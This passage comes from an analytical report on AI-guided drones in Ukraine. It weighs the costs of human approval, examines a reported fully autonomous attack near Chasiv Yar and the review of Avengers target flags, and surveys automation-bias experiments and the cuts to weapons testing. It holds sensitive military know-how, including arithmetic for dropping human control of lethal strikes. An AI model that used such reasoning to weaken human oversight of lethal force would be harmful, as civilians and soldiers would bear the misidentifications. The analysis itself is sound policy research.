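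If a rule required the pilot to keep control until impact and the drone to break off if the link failed, a guided drone would hit only when both the link survived and the guidance worked. The alternative rule would let the drone continue without the link once the pilot had approved a locked target.

| Chance that the link lasts until impact | Drones per hit if the pilot must keep control until impact | Drones per hit if approval at lock is enough |
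|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, human control until impact cancels the whole benefit of guidance and brings the success rate back to 15 percent. Each hit then takes 5.3 more drones, which cost about $2,100 at the $400 price of the cheapest models. The danger to crews is probably a bigger problem than the money, because every extra flight keeps a crew within reach of the Russian units that hunt them.

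Approval at lock requires far fewer drones. The last column assumes that the link always survives until the pilot has approved the target. If it fails before then in one flight out of ten, and those drones are wasted, the average rises from 1.3 to 1.5 drones per hit. The army then uses about one more drone for every seven hits than it would with a drone that needs no approval and chooses targets equally well. In the basic argument for erosion, this means *c* is small, so approval at lock should survive even when Ukraine puts a very high value on battlefield advantage. Control until impact has a large *c* under heavy jamming, and there the army has given it up wherever it relies on terminal guidance, without having to repeal anything. Crews keep control to the end only where the link holds, for example on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

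The calculation leaves out the pilot's time, which may be the largest burden for an army this short of people. Somebody has to watch each drone's video until the target is locked. With more autonomy, Walrus said, one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once. But guidance has already reduced the skill the job takes. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, so many more of them could approve strikes. The burden on staff will grow if the number of drones in the air grows faster than the number of people available to watch them.

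The CSIS percentages date from a time when AI-enhanced drones were rare, with 10,000 on order. By August 2026, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 types of systems with AI and machine vision to hit targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Сили оборони вже мають понад 70 систем з АІ і компʼютерним зором* (2026). This figure counts models rather than individual drones, so it doesn't show what share of drone output uses AI, but it suggests that AI guidance has moved well beyond a trial purchase. The success rates may have risen or fallen since the CSIS figures, because both Russian jamming and Ukrainian software have changed.

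### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The best-known exception to human approval is an attack that probably took place in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and the magazine published his account on 10 June 2026. Ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". Their crews had programmed them before launch. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video, and they searched for targets and attacked without anyone's approval. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People later inspected the area with ordinary drones and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

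If this happened as described, the weapons meet the definition of autonomous weapons, because no person selected the targets. Mako says it would also be the first publicly reported case of fully autonomous weapons killing people in combat, although Tom's Hardware says another country probably did this earlier.

Everything known about the attack comes from Kokhanovskyy. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed them. The date is also imprecise, as Kokhanovskyy spoke of an event two years earlier and Mako puts it around mid-2024. A drone maker has an obvious commercial reason to claim a spectacular first, but a supplier also has reasons not to embarrass the government at its own embassy. The modest result also sounds more like a real trial than a sales pitch, since someone inventing the story would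 probably have claimed more than one truck.

Kokhanovskyy's account is consistent with the sources that deny that autonomous weapons exist in Ukraine. Bondar's study found that autonomy in the full sense was "not yet present on the battlefield" in early 2025, but it described what units normally used, and its interviewees could easily have been unaware of a single trial. Walrus's remark that both sides had the ability but rarely used it would also be consistent with a trial.

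The trial's results look poor. Ten guided drones with a 75 percent success rate should produce seven or eight hits if there are enough targets, but the ten in the trial produced about three. The shortfall could have innocent explanations, such as too few targets in the area, several drones diving on the same truck, or an inspection that missed some of the damage. Still, one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. Reports that the mission was a one-off are consistent with this, since an army that had found a much better way to fight would have had good reason to repeat it.

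By Bondar's account, Ukraine had no binding restriction on military AI at the time of the test, so the crews probably broke no Ukrainian rule on autonomy. But they replaced human approval of each target with a human choice of the area and moment of launch. That choice works as a safeguard only if everyone in the area is a legitimate target. It doesn't protect a resident who has stayed behind or a Russian soldier who is trying to surrender, because the drone attacks everything it detects.

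### Interceptors

The case for dropping human approval is strongest for interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. They usually attack machines with nobody on board, so a correct strike kills no one. They also have little time, since a target approaching at 500 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in about seven seconds. Euromaidan Press notes that even small delays can spoil an interception at high closing speeds. American policy already allows humans to supervise urgent defensive strikes instead of approving them.

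Ukraine depends heavily on these drones. By the summer of 2026, they accounted for nearly 30 percent of aerial kills, and their success rate with AI assistance was 95 percent at best, according to UNITED24 Media. At that rate, a crew needs 1.05 interceptors per kill on average, so better guidance could add almost nothing. Any further gain from removing the human would have to come from faster reactions or from fewer people per interception.

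Software also does much of the detecting and classifying in air defence. A Ukrainian microphone network called Zvook covers about 20,000 square kilometres and can tell a helicopter from a cruise missile or a petrol-engined drone by sound. Its detections usually appear in Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS gives its false-positive rate as 1.6 percent. If this means the share of alerts that are wrong, 16 in every thousand are mistakes. A person who checks the target on camera can catch such a mistake before an interceptor reaches a friendly aircraft, but that check would be lost if Zvook's alerts launched interceptors directly.

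Both Russian and Ukrainian interceptors can lock on to a target and pursue it, but this terminal guidance doesn't show who picks the target. A planned battery of 64 interceptors is closer to full autonomy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it will need humans only at the last step, "for now". If that step is the decision to attack, the battery complies with the ministry's rule, and the most automated interceptor system in these accounts still has a person approving the strike. The designers could remove that person later without building anything new.

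It is unclear whether the rule would stop interceptors from firing without human approval. Two of the three published versions use the word "interception", which in military English usually means stopping something in the air, so the ministry may have had air defence in mind. The version that protects only humans would not apply to a battery aimed at drones. If Ukraine exempts interceptors, this will be weak evidence that danger erodes caution, because the exemption would put few people at risk. The main danger would be to Ukraine's own pilots and to people on the ground, who also face falling wreckage from interceptions that a human has approved.

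### Front-line reports from 2026

Reports of strikes without an operator became more common in 2026. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more", autumn 2026) describes how the armed forces use AI. In the report's summary, an enthusiastic user of the software says the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square when the pilot may not even see it.

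The title and the quotation describe different things. A square on a screen is useful only to somebody looking at it, so the quotation describes software that detects the target and helps to aim while a pilot watches. This is normal practice and compatible with human approval. But a pilot who can't make out the target has little basis for rejecting the software's suggestion, which raises doubt about the quality of the approval.

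A stronger example is the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that its AI can single out a particular target, lock on and carry out the attack. LB.ua wrote in October that the drone can do this with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean two things, and the soldiers' description fits both. It could mean that nobody steers after a person has marked the target, which is terminal guidance. Or it could mean that nobody marks a target at all, which would break all three versions of the rule if the target were a person.

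Other accounts from the same months support the more modest reading. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI helps drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. The most convincing evidence of a drone choosing its own target in this war concerns a Russian one, which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage and could read the unencrypted data on its chips. Nobody has published comparable evidence about a Ukrainian drone, perhaps partly because Ukraine has examined Russian drones and discussed them with the press but has no reason to do the same with its own.

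So the public record contains one detailed claim of an unapproved Ukrainian attack and several ambiguous descriptions of drones that might be capable of one. Such attacks may well happen more often than has been reported. A drone without a link leaves no video and no record of an operator's commands, as Mako points out, and a unit that broke the rule would have little reason to publicize it.

### Why the army keeps approval

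Bondar told Nover that Ukraine "doesn't put ethical questions as the first priority" because it needs weapons that work. But officers in every branch she spoke to wanted a person in the loop because they did not trust the technology. In one case, the software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

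This account is credible. Officers who wanted to impress a Western researcher would have stressed their respect for the law of war, but these officers talked about mistakes and false positives. Later interviews also support it. According to an officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces who spoke to Euromaidan Press, drones with AI often missed things a pilot could see when soldiers tested them in battle, even Russian tanks in open fields. The officer thought the problem would be solved in time, "but our training models are not good right now".

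Missing a tank wastes a drone, but mistaking a friend for an enemy can kill a Ukrainian. A pilot who chooses the target can correct both errors, but only the second makes full autonomy dangerous to the army that uses it. The danger depends on where the drone flies. For example, if software labelled 2 percent of Ukrainian soldiers as Russian and detected a thousand soldiers in a sector where 5 percent were Ukrainian, it would mislabel one of the 50 Ukrainians. If half were Ukrainian, it would mislabel ten. A commander could therefore accept the drone ten kilometres behind Russian lines but reject it at the edge of a contested village.

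This logic doesn't protect civilians. Many towns behind Russian lines are Ukrainian and still inhabited, and a drone that mistakes a resident for a soldier there doesn't endanger the troops who launched it. An army that required human approval only to avoid friendly fire would drop the requirement in those places. The ten-drone attack is consistent with this pattern, since it was aimed at Russian positions and the misidentified soldier was Ukrainian. The little evidence available leans towards the prediction that armies protect their own first, but two incidents are far too few to settle it, particularly when one of them has a single source.

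The software is improving. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said that its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. Hipp sells the product, and a certainty score is not a measured accuracy rate. Even if 80 percent certainty means the software is right four times out of five, about 20 of every hundred strikes made without human approval would be aimed at something it had misidentified. Many of those targets would be wrecks, decoys or another kind of Russian vehicle, but few commanders would accept the other mistaken strikes near their own troops.

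An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on their wings so that software would fail to match them to its stored images. Snow can also cause errors if a model's training data included too little of it. A person can often still recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings, so human approval is more useful when the enemy is trying to deceive the software.

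Ukraine also has a political reason to require human approval. It takes part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and has supported resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal. Because it depends on foreign weapons and money, it has an interest in keeping that position. This could explain why Ukraine maintains the rule, but it does less to explain why crews follow it, since foreign governments would rarely learn about a breach. Crews have a reason to follow it even when nobody is checking, because they fear killing their own side.

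If unreliable software is the main reason for requiring human approval, the requirement should weaken as the software improves, whatever happens at the front. The timing so far fits this explanation better than the idea that danger alone weakens the rule. The ten-drone attack came soon after the shell shortage of 2023–24, as the danger explanation would predict, but the army apparently did not repeat it, even though it remained short of soldiers. Pressure on the rule returned in 2026, when both Ukraine's military position and the technology had improved. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the embassy event in June indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax the ban. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Zelensky warned in October that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.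 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, has said that Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027 at the latest.

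## How much judgement the approving human still exercises

An army can obey a rule that requires human approval and still lose most of the protection the rule was meant to give, if its analysts accept every target within seconds of the software proposing it. The Cipher Brief warns that human approval in Ukraine may be only a formality because software proposes more targets than any operator can review. This claim can be partly checked with arithmetic, but the figures needed to settle it are not public.

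### What meaningful control requires

*Meaningful human control* is the idea that a person must have real influence over the use of force, rather than just a place in the procedure. No treaty defines it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the US Defense Department to aim for it instead of a "human in the loop". In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) points out that people can exert such control in several ways, so a useful policy has to specify which.

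When a person approves targets that software has proposed, the control is meaningful if four conditions hold:

- The person has time to examine the evidence before the target moves or the next alert arrives.
- The person can see the evidence and has some idea of what the software may have left out.
- The person has the authority to refuse, and refusing doesn't bring punishment.
- The person does refuse some proposals, roughly in line with how often the software is wrong.

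The refusal rate is the easiest of these to measure, but it means little without the software's error rate. A reviewer who approves every proposal isn't doing the job if one in ten is wrong, but would be right to approve them all if the software never made a mistake.

### From an Avengers flag to a strike

Avengers, the defence ministry's target-recognition software, searches video from drones and fixed cameras for enemy vehicles and equipment. It works inside Delta's streaming tool, VEZHA. In September 2024 the ministry announced that Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 targets a week (NV, *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment*, 2024). The ministry's announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, describes automatic detections, so the figure counts targets the software flagged, not targets a person approved. The announcement does not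 specify whether a tank filmed by three drones counts once or three times.

The older figure of 12,000 targets a week is still the most specific available, but the flow may have changed a lot since then. By August 2026 the system was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detecting 70 percent of enemy targets, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. But UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions only "thousands of potential targets each month", which is hard to reconcile with 12,000 a week.

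The 70 percent figure is the share of visible equipment that the software finds, so an analyst who looks only at its alerts will miss the other 30 percent. The figure doesn't show how many of the alerts are wrong.

James Andreasen, an American army pilot who spent six months with the US-led assistance group for Ukraine, describes what people do with the flags in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*:

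1. An operator watches about thirty video feeds, chosen by unit and area.
2. An alert flashes beside one of them when Avengers finds a probable vehicle, which takes it about 2.2 seconds.
3. The operator looks at the object and classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, for example as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown".
4. The operator publishes it to a shared Delta map with the imagery, coordinates, time and the operator's own user name.
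5. The local commander, who usually has delegated authority to attack, decides whether to strike and with what. The strike crew can message the person who reported the target.

This process handles information fairly well. The commander sees the picture as well as the label, and the operator can answer "unknown" instead of guessing. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that AI recommends an attack but the operator decides. However, a unit earns points for a verified hit and none for refusing an attack.

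At least two people make a decision before a strike, and a pilot may look at the target again. Extra people catch more mistakes only if they check the target themselves. Suppose 100 flags are wrong, and the operator and the commander would each catch half the mistakes they examined. If they judge independently, 25 mistakes get through, compared with 50 if the commander trusts the operator's label.

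### Whether there is time to look

At 12,000 flags a week, the army has about 71 to review every hour. If each review takes one minute, it needs one or two people on duty at all times. If each takes ten minutes, it needs about 12 on duty, which comes to 2,000 hours of work a week, or 40 people working 50 hours each.

The volume of flags in 2024 was certainly too much for one operator, but the armed forces as a whole could still have reviewed them carefully, because even a very short-handed army can find 40 people to do it. The average rate understates the load in busy hours, though. If a third of a day's flags arrived during a two-hour Russian assault, the rate would be 286 an hour.

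| Review time per flag | People on duty at 71 flags an hour | People on duty at 286 flags an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 5 |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 48 |

The extra people would also have to be available where they are needed. A brigade under attack may get hundreds of flags while analysts elsewhere have little to do. Delta helps because it lets people far from the fighting open the same video. But a truck may not stay in the open for ten minutes, so some reviews have to be short however many people are available.

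AI can also save analysts hours of searching, and they could spend some of that time checking what it has found. Whether they do so or are given more feeds to watch depends on their commanders.

Nobody has published how many people review Avengers flags, how long they take, how many flags they reject or how often the rejected flags were wrong. The share of strikes that begin with a flag is also unknown. Delta verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. That is about 15,000 a week, more than the 12,000 weekly flags reported in 2024, so many strikes probably started some other way. Delta stores times and user names, so the ministry could probably calculate at least review times and rejection rates.

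### Experiments on deference to machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People with this bias act on wrong advice or overlook what the machine didn't flag. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and then gave them a robot's opinion. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50 percent after the robot's unreliable advice, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. The subjects had seen pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike beforehand, and they seem to have taken the task seriously.

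Military subjects have deferred much less in more recent studies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the other participants in 9.0 percent. These percentages are based on all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the others, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

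Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. I think this overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to count cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each should have received it about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, nearly all of them.

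*Black Box Warfare*, a larger study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. The results don't show that more detail would help reviewers catch mistakes, because reviewers can become more willing to approve strikes without judging them better.

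*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched filmed encounters and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct AI-style labels on people and objects, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. The trainees knew that labels could be wrong, and they could see for themselves whether a man was carrying a rifle or a camera. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

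Expertise probably explains part of the difference between these results and the robot experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who have an incentive to finish quickly. Ukrainian pilots are experts too, and Andreasen reports that experienced crews often fly the last stretch by hand instead of deferring to the software, because they hit more targets that way.

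None of these military experiments reproduced the tenth hour of a night shift with hundreds of alerts. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) comes closer on time pressure, though its participants were civilians. The researchers showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated recognition system's answer, which was right 92.3 percent of the time. They changed their answers more often after the two-second views (17.7 percent of trials) than after the ten-second ones (14.8 percent). When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every speed. The drop was larger with less viewing time, but the system made too few errors for the researchers to be confident of that difference.

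Workload and fatigue also affect how well people catch automation's mistakes. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a problem the automation had missed for each unit their workload rose above their own average. The figure for fatigue was 1.40. Better software may not solve this. People get used to a consistently accurate system being right, and an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that they make more automation-bias errors with such a system.

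### Is human approval an illusion?

Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh scholar of AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He argued that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He thinks everyone is happy if an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but that nothing changes if the operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

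That last step is wrong if taken literally, because an operator who correctly refuses a strike saves whoever it would have hit. People noticed the mistake when software labelled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian.

The argument is stronger as a point about incentives. An operator who wrongly approves a target can partly blame the software, but one who wrongly refuses lets the enemy escape and has nothing else to blame. A correct refusal often goes unnoticed because nothing happens. An operator who cares mainly about avoiding trouble will therefore approve. Fear of killing their own side gives soldiers a reason to refuse, but it doesn't protect civilians in occupied towns.

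Maoz (2026), in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War*, also calls human oversight an illusion, but on the grounds that nobody really understands how AI works inside. This objection matters less for Avengers than for software that infers from phone records that someone is a fighter, because an analyst can check a picture for a howitzer without knowing how the software found it.

One reply to Hoskins is that even imperfect approval removes many errors. Suppose 10 percent of 12,000 weekly flags are wrong. A reviewer who accepted wrong advice 8 percent of the time, like the West Point cadets, would let 96 of the 1,200 mistakes through. One who accepted half would still stop 600. But people also reject correct advice. In the face-matching experiment, they were right 65 percent of the time alone and 79 percent with help, still below the system's 92 percent. Kahn and colleagues write that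 when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it. So the case for human approval as a filter depends on people being better than the software at spotting its mistakes. Ukrainian officers' complaints about missed tanks and misidentified soldiers suggest that people often still were in 2026.

Approval also makes a particular person responsible. Delta attaches a user name to each published target, so an investigator can ask that user why they identified the target as a howitzer. But blaming the user is unfair if they had four seconds to decide, and it may protect the commander who set that pace. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), calls such approval "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Carey proposes that commanders decide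 earlier, by choosing which kinds of target a drone may attack and marking zones on a map where it may act alone for a limited time. The drone could enforce those limits without a radio link.

Carey's proposal gives commanders time to think, but it protects civilians only if the map is right. A family that returns to its village after an officer has marked the area empty has no protection until the permission expires. Ukraine may soon face this problem. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* notes that the models trained on Avengers data also support drones that detect targets independently within a defined area.

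To help the review process resist overload, The Cipher Brief suggests limiting the number of priority alerts each person receives, removing duplicates, showing confidence scores and auditing how often people overrule the software. It also suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. A limit of 20 alerts an hour would give a reviewer three minutes for each, and the average flow of 2024 would then need four people on duty. During an assault, either more people would have to join or some targets would wait and perhaps escape. An army could also test reviewers' judgement directly by adding known mistakes to the queue, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. This would work even if nobody knew how often the software was wrong.

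### Threat or sheer volume?

If approval in Ukraine has become less careful, the threat to the country's survival may not be the cause. In the face-matching and workload experiments, people checked less well when they were rushed or had heavy workloads, even though nobody was in danger. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* raises the same worry about Svod, a Russian command system, although Russia's survival isn't at stake. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US Army, which also faced no such threat, used AI so that 20 people could do the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

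A larger volume of targets can weaken restraint even when every review is careful. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back because they couldn't find or hit everything. Once they can, destruction may grow enormously even if no approval is wrong. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky doesn't claim to have measured the effect.

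Commanders' choices can look like failures of individual judgement. War on the Rocks (2026) blames institutions that reward speed and volume, because their software then narrows the options before a commander sees them. A similar dispute concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza. Press reports described approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would not have addressed the main problem.

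A threat to survival could still make commanders accept weaker evidence, or leave too few rested people to check it. Delta's records might distinguish these effects from that of volume. If rejections fell whenever each analyst had more flags to review, even in quiet months, volume would be the likelier cause. A fall in the most dangerous weeks, while workload and the software's accuracy stayed the same, would suggest that the threat was responsible. At the 2024 rate, about 40 reviewers could have given every flag ten minutes on average, so a shortage of soldiers would be a weak excuse for hasty approval.

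## Testing and official approval before weapons reach the front

Tests can reveal faults in a drone, such as a charge that explodes at launch or guidance that loses a moving truck, before a crew discovers them in combat. A human reviewer can reject a wrong target but can't fix these faults. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new weapon. By the end of 2026, the official limit for a drone was ten working days, and the defence ministry could rely on the manufacturer's documents.

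### The route before 2022

Kateryna Bondar, the former government adviser who studied Ukraine's autonomous weapons, also reconstructed the older approval process in CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*. Once a prototype existed, it went through four steps:

1. Factory tests showed whether the prototype worked.
2. A commission of military representatives held state trials and compared the results with the original requirements.
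3. Officials codified the weapon, which meant giving it a stock number in a NATO-style supply catalogue.
4. Officials approved it for operation, and troops could then use it.

Codification strictly means only the cataloguing, but Ukrainian officials now use the word for the whole approval process. Military representatives stationed at the factories checked quality and costs during production.

Despite appearing thorough, the system delivered little. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said in 2021 that industry had met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020. About a fifth of the development projects in 2020 had been running for 20 years or more with few results, and government sources told CSIS that such projects were often just a means of corruption. Corruption also weakened the factory inspections. The benefit of the old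 checks, *B* in the argument for erosion, was therefore smaller than the list of steps suggests.

Cutting the tests also saved relatively little time. Acquiring a weapon took about 11 years on average before the invasion and now takes 18 months, or as little as six months for small expendable systems, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. Testing and approval accounted for no more than two of the 11 years, so most of the saving must have come from other changes, mainly buying working prototypes that private companies had developed with their own money.

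### Successive cuts to the approval process

When the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine already had an emergency procedure for supplying defence goods during armed aggression, set out in government resolution No. 345 of February 2015. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists the resolution first among the legal acts in *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. After the invasion, the government let new systems skip the full adoption process, including state trials, and enter combat with only an approval for operation. That approval is valid only in wartime, so the state trials are formally suspended, and officials expect every system to go through full adoption once the fighting ends.

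The government later shortened what remained.

| Date | What the government dropped | What it kept | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Full adoption, including state trials | Approval for operation | Up to two years for one or two drones; then seven drones in 30 days |
| October–November 2023 | Some meetings and lengthy tests | Military testing | Up to several months; then a limit of 20 days |
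| May 2024 | Duplicate reviews of documents | Five documents, including a test report | 20 days; then 10 days |
| March 2026 | Proof that the state needs the model, state approval of its specifications, state quality control of drones | Technical evaluation, plus the manufacturer's own quality certificate | The ministry announced no new limit |
| November 2026 | Notice to the General Staff that the army needs a drone, repeat checks of jamming equipment | Review of characteristics and test results, proof that explosives are safe | 10 working days for drones, 10 days for jamming equipment that has passed joint trials |

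The early figures come from ministers who were promoting their own reforms. Reznikov's figure of seven drones approved in 30 days, reported by Egypt Independent, doesn't show how long any one approval took, since some of the drones may have been waiting much longer. In October 2023 Fedorov, then digital minister, said that approval now took "only a few days", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023). A month later the government set the limit at 20 days, so a few days was probably the best case. Bondar found that even after the limit fell to ten days, approvals could take up to three months, although drones and jamming equipment often got through within two weeks.

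Much of the testing had moved to the manufacturer. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Only five documents*, the company submits five documents: a description of the weapon, a test programme, a test report, draft specifications and design documents. A ministry commission then reviews them. Manufacturers that can't do their own testing can ask to use military training grounds, though this may take longer. Drones also had a simpler route, in which a General Staff directorate ran the tests itself and issued the approval.

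The document review has some effect, as the ministry's list of the most common faults in applications includes specifications that the manufacturer never tested. But the test report has to confirm only the characteristics that the manufacturer declared. It doesn't have to cover whether software can tell a soldier from a farmer unless the company claims this ability or the military has separately asked for it.

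The reform of 2 March 2026 changed both planning and safety rules. It dropped the requirement to prove need, so companies could codify products that nobody had yet planned to buy, but this removed no test. The government also let manufacturers codify ammunition without demonstration trials if state representatives had approved the earlier trial programme and taken part in it. This avoids repeating trials while keeping independent oversight of the earlier ones.

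Ukraine cut oversight further for drones and short-range jamming equipment. The state can now buy them with only a certificate from the manufacturer and no further state oversight, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The law firm Sayenko Kharenko explains in *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* that the manufacturer takes full responsibility for the product's declared parameters, safety and technical condition. Bondar had already found that military representatives rarely supervised production at private companies, so for many of these companies the change probably made the rule match existing practice.

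Holding manufacturers responsible for failures can replace inspection only if someone can trace a failure to the factory. This is often hard with FPV drones. A drone may fail to reach its target because of jamming, pilot error or a badly soldered joint, and the evidence is in a field under Russian drone surveillance.

The government simplified codification again on 25 November 2026. Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi said new weapons had to reach the army as fast as possible, according to Ukrinform. Drone manufacturers no longer have to wait for the General Staff or another command to establish a need for their model. If jamming equipment has passed joint trials with the military, officials must accept the trial report and may not repeat the checks or ask for extra documents. Without joint trials, the company submits its factory test records and is responsible for their accuracy, according to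 Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд спростив кодифікацію українських БпЛА і РЕБ* (2026). Makers of explosives can now approve their own specifications, but they still have to prove that the product is safe and effective. The ministry said it would keep checking characteristics and test results, according to Korrespondent.net's *Кабмин ускорил кодификацию оборонной продукции* (2026).

Much of this had supposedly happened in March, when the ministry announced that codification no longer depended on a confirmed need. Either the March amendments left the requirement in another rule, or officials kept asking for the confirmation anyway. The new deadline of ten working days, usually two weeks, is no faster than the ten-day limit in place since 2024. Any time saved comes before that period begins. For drones, the November reform therefore removed far less protection than the March one, though both were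 called simplification.

### Drones that reached the front without approval

Early in the war, many drones reached the front without official approval, although the pre-war rules were still in force. CSIS found that the military could not buy FPV drones through official channels because its nomenclature had no name for them. Volunteers raised money and supplied these drones, which were among the army's most useful new weapons.

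Codification brought some checking to drones that had previously had none, though a ten-day review of documents is a weak safeguard compared with a year of state trials. No drone factory was going to wait a year, and the realistic alternative was for volunteers to deliver drones that no official had examined. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* likewise describes an effort to deliver technology through formal channels instead of relying on volunteers.

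Some of the old rules had also become dangerous. One required drone operators to display their contact details on the aircraft, which could help the enemy identify and target them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine scraps outdated drone rules to meet battlefield needs*. In peacetime such a label helps identify the owner of a crashed drone. In war it did more harm than good, so we can't tell from its removal whether danger makes a state careless.

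Approval also covers a particular version of a drone, but many systems remain prototypes because manufacturers upgrade them constantly, sometimes every month. If each monthly version needed its own approval, the ten working days would take up nearly half the time before the next version. Under the pre-war process, between 12 and 24 newer versions would have appeared before officials approved the first. So the ministry has to either let manufacturers change an approved drone without new approval or accept that crews will fly unapproved versions. Units also take drones apart and reassemble them, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration* that it had reduced the paperwork for this.

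### How a fault at the front leads to a new version

Ukraine relies on fast correction to make up for short testing. The cycle usually runs like this:

1. A crew notices a problem, for instance that Russian jammers have started to block the drone's control frequency, and tells the manufacturer. Some companies put a QR code on the drone that connects soldiers to a support team, as the Modern War Institute describes.
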